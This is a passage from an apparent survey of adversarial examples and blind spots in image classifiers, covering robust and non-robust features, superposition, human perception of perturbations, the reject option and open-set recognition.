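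Any theorem about every possible classifier also applies to people. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that if natural photographs came from a smooth, high-dimensional generator, tiny perturbations would change what people see in most pictures. People's answers are stable, except for the effects that Elsayed and colleagues found when viewers had very little time. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator.

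Natural images have a low dimension. With d = 20 and L = 1, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues guarantees that the label can be changed for 83% of images only if the perturbation can be as large as 46% of the typical norm. A change that large would usually be obvious, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier that resists every subtle change.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the other assumption, that classes are not too tightly packed. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that was aligned with the main directions of variation and held all their sample images. For the seed photographs, the average side of this box was about 45% of the brightness range at 32 × 32 pixels and only about 5% at 96 × 96. Even if classes are packed only as tightly as they were at 32 × 32, the theorem on the cube gives no guarantee for typical changes per pixel value below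 half of the range from black to white, whereas the real attacks needed changes of around 1% or less.

These volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had only a few hundred original images per class and supplemented them with rotated, cropped and filtered copies. This may make a class look smaller than it is. But the gap is so wide that, even with a moderate error in the estimates, the theorem cannot explain why larger photographs were easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

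An attacker can also change an image in the many directions in which natural images do not vary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a classifier can be protected against these changes too. Given any input, the modified classifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce and outputs the original classifier's label for that image. Fooling it takes a perturbation at least half as large as the smallest change from one natural image to another that would have fooled the original classifier. This is not a practical defence, because it requires an exact generator of natural images and a search through its outputs for every input, but it shows that having thousands of these extra directions does not necessarily make a classifier fragile.

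## Patterns that predict the label but that people barely see

Ordinary training produces fragile classifiers, although the geometry of images doesn't seem to require it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this happens because images contain faint patterns that people barely notice but that help predict the label, on new images as well as training images. Training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns these patterns along with ears and tails. A small perturbation can then reverse the faint patterns while leaving the ears and tails in place.

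### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. For example, a feature could measure how furry an image looks.

- A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image: E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
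- A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 meets that condition, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

Suppose two features have average agreements of 0.8 and 0.3, and a perturbation within the cap can lower either one by 0.5. The first falls to 0.3 and is robust because it is still positive, while the second falls to −0.2 and now points to the wrong label. With a small enough cap, both would be robust.

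Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a problem in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, so the best classifier has an exact formula. A made-up example with two independent measurements shows how fragility arises. The first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Used alone, the first measurement gives the right label 84% of the time and the second 99.4%. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 125.

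A typical member of the positive class then scores 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Lowering the small measurement by 0.06 reduces the score by 7.5, which changes the label, while lowering the large one by 0.06 reduces it by only 0.06. The classifier scales a change by each measurement's natural spread, but the attacker's norm measures only its raw size. Ilyas and colleagues prove that in this setting, vulnerability comes entirely from this mismatch.

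Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the general definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary images. For the imaginary camera that produces only even pixel values, one such counterpart is a reliable measure of furriness whose sign is reversed whenever a pixel value is odd. This feature is useful and non-robust, yet it doesn't depend on any faint predictive pattern. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a similar case by adding a fragile, useless feature to a robust, useful one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such constructions, and rest their claim on experiments that would have failed if all non-robust features were of this type.

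### Training on images that look mislabelled

Their main experiment has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class t, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next class in the list.
3. Use a targeted attack to find a small perturbation that makes the classifier label the image t.
4. Replace the image's correct label with t.
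5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these altered images and their new labels only.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the change to each image was capped at an L2 norm of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is a little over two steps of an 8-bit pixel value. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with every label wrong. A picture of a cat might be labeled "dog", though nothing visible in it suggests a dog.

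Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
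| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because if every image that looks like a cat is labeled "dog", a classifier that learns what cats look like will call every cat in the test set a dog and score close to zero. The new classifier could reach 43.7% only by learning something about dogs from the perturbations and recognizing it in ordinary photographs of dogs.

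This rules out the view that adversarial examples arise because classifiers rely on quantities that mean nothing in ordinary images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies to critics, describes a classifier that gives a large weight to such a quantity. An attacker could easily exploit it, but a new classifier trained on the resulting images would learn to rely on the same meaningless quantity and fail on the test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-label procedure to medical images, where even to a radiologist the altered training images would look unchanged but mislabelled.

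The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on different samples of the same distribution tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools them all. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found shared errors between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. The result also helps explain why networks give wrong answers with high confidence, since the perturbation adds what the network has learned to treat as good evidence for the wrong class.

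### Objections and replies

**Visible features could leak into the perturbations.** An attack that pushes a cat picture towards "dog" may make it very slightly more dog-like in ways that people could recognise if the change were larger. When the new labels are random, this slight change would be the only visible evidence related to them, and a network could learn to amplify it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear model that used only ten features from a robust linear classifier. The model scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images, well above guessing, but 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule images, below guessing. Goh concluded that leakage explains part of the random-label result but that the fixed-rule result is sound. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed rule partly to deal with this problem.

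**The labels themselves carry information.** In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a network until it scored 63.1% on CIFAR-10 test images, then ran it on the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it misclassified, left them unperturbed, and used its wrong predictions as their labels. A new network trained on these alone scored 49.7% on the test images. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing labeled by an MNIST digit classifier correctly classified 91% of MNIST digits. Wallace interprets these results as distillation, in which a new model recovers what an old one learned by training on its predictions, even the wrong ones.

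The reply is that distillation is another name for the same thing. A moderately accurate network may label a horse on a green background "frog", and a second network trained on that label learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true. The copied knowledge has to be useful on new images, or the second network would score badly. This is fair, but Wallace's experiment still shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible patterns, since a green background is easy to see. The case for faint patterns depends on the fixed-rule images, where relying on the visible content would lead a network to wrong answers.

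**Training on some adversarial examples does not help a network classify ordinary images.** Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one network while ten others still answer correctly. Each step lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and the other ten networks' loss for the right class. With perturbations capped at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment, a network trained on PGD examples scored 23.7% on the ordinary test set, and one trained on the non-transferring examples scored 2.5%. The second network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

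Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise when the data contain no faint patterns. Each of his images was all black (−1) or all white (+1) with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white under perturbations of up to 0.9. A deep network was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

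Ilyas and colleagues reply that they did not mean to deny that such bugs exist. They claim that removing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also point out that Nakkiran's attack eliminated learning along with transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts. Nakkiran's result also partly answers Wallace, because the original network agrees with the labels on the non-transferring images, yet a new network cannot recover the original network's knowledge from those images.

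Nakkiran's results only partly support the reply's claim that networks trained on the fixed-rule images follow the faint patterns more than the visible ones. The claim held for L2 attacks, by 33.2% to 27.3%, but with the L-infinity cap the network followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

### How common are the bugs?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples exploit shared patterns and how many exploit quirks of one trained network. They gave each example to four networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights, and measured how far the networks' average answer moved. If it hardly moved, they counted the example as a bug. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about 64% of successful examples were bugs by their loosest threshold when perturbations were capped at 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. Smaller perturbations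 are apparently enough to exploit one network's quirks, while a standard attack that is allowed larger ones mostly finds shared patterns.

Small changes to an image also tend to undo bugs. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured examples made with Nakkiran's attack, about 86% went back to their correct labels, while ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong labels 95% of the time. But the sorting of bugs from useful features assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same useful features, so a useful feature that only one of them learned would count as a bug.

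The result of a related experiment is less certain than that of the relabelling one. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, one trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with some robustness, which suggested that fragility comes largely from the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained original.

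Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had returned to using fragile features. Robust features may contain fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated artefacts of the dataset.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a broader challenge about what should count as "useful". They gave images containing mainly non-robust features to networks that learn without labels, by matching altered views of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. Across four ways of training on CIFAR-10, including the usual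 one with labels, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between different ways of training.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because a pattern can predict a label well and still be of little help in filling in a missing patch. But it narrows the explanation of transfer, because the way of training should have mattered much less if every learner were equally likely to pick up these patterns.

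The patterns can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust networks classify more accurately than standard ones, and traces the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### More features than dimensions

A rival explanation starts from how networks store what they have learned. In this literature, a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for a concept such as "fur" or "wheel". A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than n of them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

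Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i and aᵢ for how strongly an image activates it. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. Each term in the sum is interference. On ordinary images few features are active, so the interference is small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, in whatever combination makes the interference add up. If 100 features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1, and the perturbation activates each by 0.05, the network reads 0.5 units of "wheel" in a picture with no wheel in it. The arithmetic is the same as for small changes to many pixels, but it can happen again at every layer.

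Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Reducing vulnerability through adversarial training also reduced the number of features stored per unit. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

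Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust ImageNet networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, as one would expect if robust networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the difference, but the activity of robust networks may also vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so not all attacks cause a large increase.

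Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built an artificial task in which the correct label is always computable, even after an attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network stored the classes without overlap, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

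The same task helps explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations between the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

Evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the class scores in vision transformers, a common alternative to convolutional networks, and tested whether overlap between classes predicted which other class scores an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units, but that network labeled only 59% of ordinary images correctly. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 under light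 weight decay and rose to 0.79 as weight decay increased. So overlap between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with enough units to keep the classes separate, although earlier layers may hold many more features in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### Telling the two accounts apart

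Both accounts are consistent with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, so a new network can learn from them. Both accounts also explain transfer, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to shared patterns in the images and Stevinson and colleagues to shared arrangements of features inside the networks. They differ over where the fragility lies. For Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern is fragile if a small change to the image can reverse it. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

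The clearest test would be to reduce superposition in an ordinary image classifier without adversarial training, keeping the training images and clean accuracy the same. Robust accuracy should rise sharply if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, but barely change if non-robust features are, because the network would still rely on patterns that a small perturbation reverses. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for controlling superposition in real models, so they could not run this test.

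An easier test would repeat the relabelling procedure on Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, whose inputs contain no hidden patterns. If a new network still learned the correct classes from the relabelled inputs, the same result on images would no longer be evidence that they contain non-robust features. Both causes could also operate at once, as Stevinson and colleagues believe.

### Texture and other shortcuts

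Classifiers also rely on cues that people see easily but give little weight. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people went by shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so only about 22% of the time. Training the same design on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, raised its figure to about 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than from the network's design.

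In 2020 Geirhos and other colleagues named the general pattern in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule, such as recognising an animal by its usual background, that works on the standard test set but fails under more demanding conditions. Relying on a non-robust feature fits this description, because it fails when an attacker alters the image. Texture bias, however, supports Ilyas and colleagues only indirectly. It shows that networks and people can solve the same task with different evidence, but not that any of the evidence is invisible to people.

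### Are people immune?

If the faint patterns are part of ordinary images, the human visual system might also respond to them a little. Researchers have looked for such a response in three main ways.

**Brief glimpses.** In a 2018 study, Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They showed people each image for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns to stop them from examining it further in memory. Participants then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The strongest evidence came from a condition in which the picture showed neither class and the perturbation pushed the networks towards one of them. People chose that class more often than the other. In another condition, the perturbation pushed the networks to classify a cat as a dog or the reverse, and people made more mistakes than when the researchers added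 the same perturbation upside down. Flipping the perturbation changes neither its size nor its contrast, so general degradation of the image cannot explain the difference.

The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to notice on a screen. The images fooled networks most of the time but had a modest effect on people. The experiment shows that some of what fools networks also sways a person's first impression, but it doesn't show that people with time to look would be fooled.

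In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images, mostly meaningless patterns, that a network had labelled with confidence. People had unlimited time to guess which label the network had chosen. When the alternative was a label picked at random from the other images, they chose the network's label about three quarters of the time.

That is a large effect, but it is weak evidence about small perturbations, because most of the images were not altered photographs. A person who sees yellow and black stripes can also guess that a machine labeled the image "school bus" rather than "penguin" without seeing a bus. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued that agreement between people and networks is weaker and more variable than this effect suggests, and depends heavily on which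 images and alternative labels the experimenters choose.

In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues published *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They made two altered copies of one photograph, each perturbed toward a different class, and asked people questions such as "Which image is more cat-like?" The original photograph might show nothing like a cat. With no time limit, people picked the copy perturbed toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

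This is the best evidence that people register some of the same patterns as networks, because the changes were so small and nobody was rushed. But the preference was slight and appeared only when averaged over many choices. Participants compared two pictures rather than naming what they saw, and there is no evidence that any of them mistook the photograph for a cat. The researchers attribute the effect to statistical regularities of natural images that affect both people and networks, which fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

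In all three designs, the images came from attacks on networks. An attacker can fool a network by following its gradients, but nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system, so people have only ever faced attacks transferred from networks. This difference may explain some of their apparent immunity, but nobody knows how much.

### Do robust classifiers sort images as people do?

If networks make mistakes because they use evidence that people ignore, training them to resist small perturbations might make them see more like people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers' robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62% against perturbations capped at 4/255, which was high by the standards of the field.

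The researchers searched for pictures on which two of the classifiers strongly disagreed. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator, rather than altering photographs, until one classifier was confident of one class, say "lion", and the other of a different class, say "race car". With eight classes and six pairs of classifiers, this produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, and each picture was judged ten times.

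A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them, no better than chance.

These last figures sound worse than they are. The average over the four classifiers must be exactly 50%, because on every picture the two targeted classifiers give opposite answers and the person has to side with one of them. But it is informative that no classifier did better than the others, because Reznik and colleagues show with a simulation that a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have scored about 86%, even on pictures designed to target it.

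Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, although with only 17 classifiers a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed.

The study did not include ordinary classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training had brought these networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that it helps. In that work, researchers made MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people's labels tended to match the robust network's. The newer study's pictures came from a generator and covered only eight classes, and all its classifiers had been trained to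 resist the same kind of perturbation.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the objective of adversarial training, which requires a stable label within a small distance of each training image but does not directly constrain where the boundaries between classes should lie further away. Their images were not confined to those small neighbourhoods, yet people usually agreed on what the pictures showed.

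## Blind spots: confident errors where training data are missing

Nearly all possible images lie far from a classifier's training images, and the classifier gives each of them a label too. Researchers often call a confident wrong answer a blind spot, but they use the term for three different problems:

- **A region with no training data where the classifier still answers confidently.** A network trained to read digits may be almost certain that a picture resembling television static is a 6.
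- **A recurring kind of real picture that the classifier gets wrong.** *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines this as a group of images, united by a concept people can understand, on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. A classifier might recognise most stop signs, for instance, but miss those partly covered by snow.
- **A large, meaningful change to which the classifier does not respond.** A photograph of a goose can turn step by step into a picture of a dog while the label stays "goose".

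Szegedy and colleagues also applied the term to adversarial examples in 2013.

### The option of not answering

Long before deep networks became common, engineers worried about inputs that a classifier should refuse to label. Refusing is now called the reject option, and C. K. Chow analysed the best rule for it in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal. If the most likely label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should refuse whenever p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it should answer only if one label has a probability above 80%, and a person can deal with the other inputs.

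Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous. Training data usually contain such digits, so a classifier can learn to give both labels a probability near 50%, and Chow's rule will reject the input. A photograph of a shoe is novel to a classifier trained on digits, and the training data don't determine what probabilities it should get. Software that rejects novel inputs therefore usually measures how closely an input resembles the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples among the possible sources of novelty, along with broken sensors, gaps in the training set and gradual changes in the data.

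Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* names input that differs significantly from the training data as an important potential source of errors when neural networks are used in industry. It also describes a procedure for measuring how novel an input is.

In most tests of image recognition, every test image belongs to a class that the classifier was trained on. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, studied what happens when some images belong to unknown classes. They measured how open a problem is with the formula

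openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) ),

where the target classes are those the classifier has to identify. If all three numbers are 10, openness is zero. If the test images come from 100 classes instead, it is 57%.

Scheirer and colleagues used a linear SVM that recognises dogs as an example. Its decision boundary is a flat plane, and everything on one side is labelled "dog", however far it is from any photograph of a dog. If the other training images showed only birds and frogs, a raccoon could easily fall on the dog side. Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk as the share of the space labelled "dog" that lies far from all the training dogs. To reduce it, they added a second, parallel plane and labelled only inputs between the two as dogs. This excludes much of the space that was previously labelled "dog", but the region between the planes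 is still unbounded, so it still contains inputs far from any training dog.

Their paper appeared in a journal in July 2013, five months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. It explained why a classifier would label things absent from its training data, but it dealt with points far from that data, whereas adversarial examples lie right beside it.

### Paying people to find confident errors

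Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* points out that people check a classifier's answer, such as whether a photo shows a cat, only when its confidence is low. This makes confident errors hard to find. They are called "unknown unknowns", in contrast to "known unknowns", where the classifier's confidence is low.

In 2011 *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, described a system that paid people to find classifiers' blind spots. The classifiers they tested labelled web pages, not images. One detected hate speech and the other adult content, so that advertisers could avoid both. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contained hate speech. If a hate speech classifier gets 5% of each kind of page wrong, someone checking random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages it wrongly flagged.

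Workers recruited online submitted pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that other people confirmed. In the first version, they waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added an instant verdict from the classifier. Workers then mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each direction of error and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents only for pages on which the classifier was wrong and almost certain.

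For comparison, student interns checked a sample of pages spread evenly across confidence scores, which finds more errors than a random sample. They found errors in 16% of pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier. Among the pages that workers submitted, the error rates were over 25% and 27%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' advantage, because they saw the classifier's classification before submitting a page and could leave out pages it got right.

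Attenberg and colleagues also examined whether these errors were isolated. They trained a new classifier only on the pages that workers had found, and it did well on other pages from the same collection. It did badly on the errors from the interns' sample, and a classifier trained on the interns' errors did badly on the workers'. The workers had apparently found whole kinds of page that the original classifier missed, much like the snow-covered stop signs, while ordinary checking had mostly found borderline cases.

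### Why confidence can be high far from the data

A classifier with ten labels has to divide 100% of the probability among them, so it cannot answer "none of these", and at least one label always gets 10% or more. A threshold such as Chow's can reject an unfamiliar image only if every label gets a low probability. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, report that this happens for only a small fraction of images from unknown classes.

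Classifiers can make confident errors where training data are missing partly because softmax confidence rises when all the scores grow in proportion. In a linear classifier, ignoring any constant terms, multiplying every number in the input by ten also multiplies every score by ten. This moves the input further from the decision boundary and raises confidence, even though the input contains no more evidence for the predicted class than before.

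Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep ReLU networks behave in the same way. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The network's confidence in one of the labels then approaches 100%. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a finite number of linear regions.
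2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the line from x outwards must eventually stay in the same region for good.
3. In that last region, every score changes at a constant rate along the line. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit.

A confidence threshold cannot reject these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help either, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit.

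The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so no image can be infinitely far from the training data. To test how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then lowered any value above the maximum to the maximum. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images. The typical multiplier for this network was about 8, which pushes most values past the maximum, so these images were mostly white with coloured specks.

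In radial basis function (RBF) networks, by contrast, scores depend on the distance to stored examples and fade to zero far from all of them. Hein and colleagues also proved that, with ten classes, every probability therefore approaches 10%. Learning from examples thus does not inevitably produce high confidence far from the data, but Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that deep RBF networks are hard to train.

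### Meaningless images with familiar labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes images and keeps, for each class, the one that the network assigns to that class with the most confidence. One version changed pixel values individually and produced static. The other evolved small programs that compute each pixel's colour from its position. Such programs tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

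| Network trained on | Kind of picture | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The researchers had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but most of the results looked nothing like their labels. Static usually failed to fool the ImageNet network, although the network assigned it at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

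Many of the regular patterns contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Extra copies apparently counted as extra evidence, even if no real object has that many.

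Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because networks learn to tell classes apart, which only requires dividing up the space of images. The region a network assigns to a class can be far larger than the region that photographs of the class occupy, so an image deep inside the assigned region can get high confidence even if it is far from any photograph. Scheirer and colleagues had described the same problem in the linear SVM's classification of dogs.

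Different networks also shared some of these errors. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing. Both networks are more than ten years old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Teaching a classifier to recognise the unfamiliar

One remedy is to add a class for meaningless images and retrain. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not help with MNIST. After 15 rounds, the evolutionary algorithm still produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

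Bendale and Boult replaced softmax with a method called OpenMax, which compares the whole pattern of an image's class scores with the average pattern for the winning class. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, but an image evolved only to be classified as a hammerhead usually doesn't, so OpenMax can reject it. In one of their examples, softmax gave a meaningless image a 100% probability of being a baseball, while OpenMax gave it 0%.

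Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over all labels when given images of noise. This worked for the noise itself, but on CIFAR-10 a search near the noise images still found images on which the network's average confidence was 98.5%. They then adapted adversarial training, using the nearby image they could find that made the network most confident in place of each noise image. The average confidence on images found by the search fell to 11.2%.

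The benefit depended on the kind of unfamiliar image. With a threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary network also accepted 78% of photographs of house numbers, and the new training reduced this to 12%. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other classes, the share fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. Training a network on noise apparently does little to help it recognise that an animal is of an unknown kind.

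Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including the four covered by *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Chow's approach also remains in use. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) combines it with conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled examples to give guarantees about errors. These guarantees hold for any data distribution, but standard conformal prediction assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. That assumption is reasonable when a digit classifier receives an ambiguous digit, but not when it receives a photograph of a shoe.

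### Are adversarial examples blind spots?

Adversarial examples are close to the training data, at least when measured in pixels, whereas blind spots are usually described as errors on inputs far from it. Bendale and Boult hoped to detect adversarial examples from the pattern of class scores instead. Their method, OpenMax, rejected a photograph of a hammerhead shark that had been altered so that the network labelled it "scuba diver". But they expected it to miss a hammerhead altered to be labelled "great white shark", because the scores for the two species are too similar. They left adversarial examples out of their main experiments.

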